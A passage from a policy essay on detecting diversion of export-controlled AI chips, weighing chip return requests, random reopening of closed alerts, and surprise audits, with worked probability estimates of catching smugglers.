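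Some honest owners will miss the deadline because of a holiday, a customs mix-up or a lost parcel. If honest owners were late on 2% of requests and 1% of the chips were diverted, 300 requests would produce about six false alarms and cover about three diverted chips. Officials should therefore treat a late chip as a reason to visit, not as proof of smuggling.

A smuggler could respond by sending a substitute with a copied serial number. The cryptographic identity check described earlier would expose a working substitute, but not a dead one.

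The smuggler could also try to bring the real chip back in time. Avellar and Grunewald say the tight deadline helps confirm that a chip was already in the country. But a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes only about four hours, so a well-organized smuggler might be able to return one chip within 48 hours. Returning 20 would be much harder, and the smuggler would have to persuade each buyer to take a working chip out of service. A 24-hour deadline would make this less practical, as would requesting several chips from the same site at once.

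Foreign consent may be the hardest problem, for both the return requests and the register. BIS can make compliance with return requests a condition of a new export license. It has less power over someone who bought older chips from a reseller, and a host government may dislike US diplomats ordering local companies to hand over equipment. Accredited local auditors could collect the chips instead, but BIS would then have to trust them.

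### Reopening closed alerts

Return requests cover every registered chip, including the many that answer pings normally. Officials looking for camouflage could instead reopen a random sample of the alerts they have already closed. If a smuggler has 40 diverted chips whose alerts officials closed as breakdowns, and officials reopen 5% of closed alerts, the chance of reaching at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

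This assumes that each chip has its own alert, that officials draw each alert independently, and that the second check always exposes a diversion. If the second check exposes a diversion only half the time, the chance of catching at least one diverted chip falls to 64%. If one "site offline" alert covers all 40 chips, the chance of reopening it is 5%. Officials should therefore draw serial numbers instead of alerts.

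The second check also has to differ from the first, so a different official should ask for the chip or an outside record instead of rereading the operator's repair ticket.

With a three-day grace period, the earlier example produced about 8,600 reports a year from 100,000 chips. Even if officials closed every report, reopening 5% of them would add about 430 checks a year, or fewer than two per working day. Operators would have to keep dead chips, or evidence of what happened to them, for some time after a case closed. A published time limit would keep that burden from being open-ended.

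Random reopening also gives officials data they can't get by following up only suspicious cases. If 430 decisive checks of randomly chosen closed alerts found no diversion, officials could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.7% of closed alerts concealed diversion. They could also use the results to correct a scoring model that had learned to treat every closed alert as harmless. Because the selection is random, a smuggler who saw officials reopen one case couldn't use it to predict which they would reopen next.

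### Periodic audits and surprise visits

The Chip Security Act lists "periodic on-site audits" among the mechanisms the Commerce Secretary may choose. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not require random or short-notice visits, so operators could move incriminating equipment before auditors arrived. But the word doesn't seem to forbid surprise visits, so the Secretary could set a minimum number of audits per year and choose the dates at random.

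Advance notice may have helped the group in the Super Micro case, who allegedly changed serial-number stickers the day before the BIS inspection. That would have been harder with only a few hours' notice, but surprise alone would not have exposed replicas already on the shelves.

Surprise visits don't necessarily find diversions sooner on average. If officials visit every January, a smuggler who diverts chips in February has about 11 months before the next audit. If they instead visit with probability 1/12 each month, the average wait is 12 months. The smuggler can't count on any safe period, since officials might come within weeks, but there is also a 12% chance that nobody comes for two years. A guaranteed yearly audit with extra random visits avoids both the predictable safe period and the long gaps. Rehman also favors surprise inspections alongside scheduled ones.

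Avellar and Grunewald allow for unannounced inspections, but their procedure has the operator upload its inventory, rack map and the names of its representatives beforehand. An operator that received this request would know that inspectors were coming. Officials could avoid this by making every operator keep the documents on file and update them each quarter, or by requesting them from many sites and visiting only a few.
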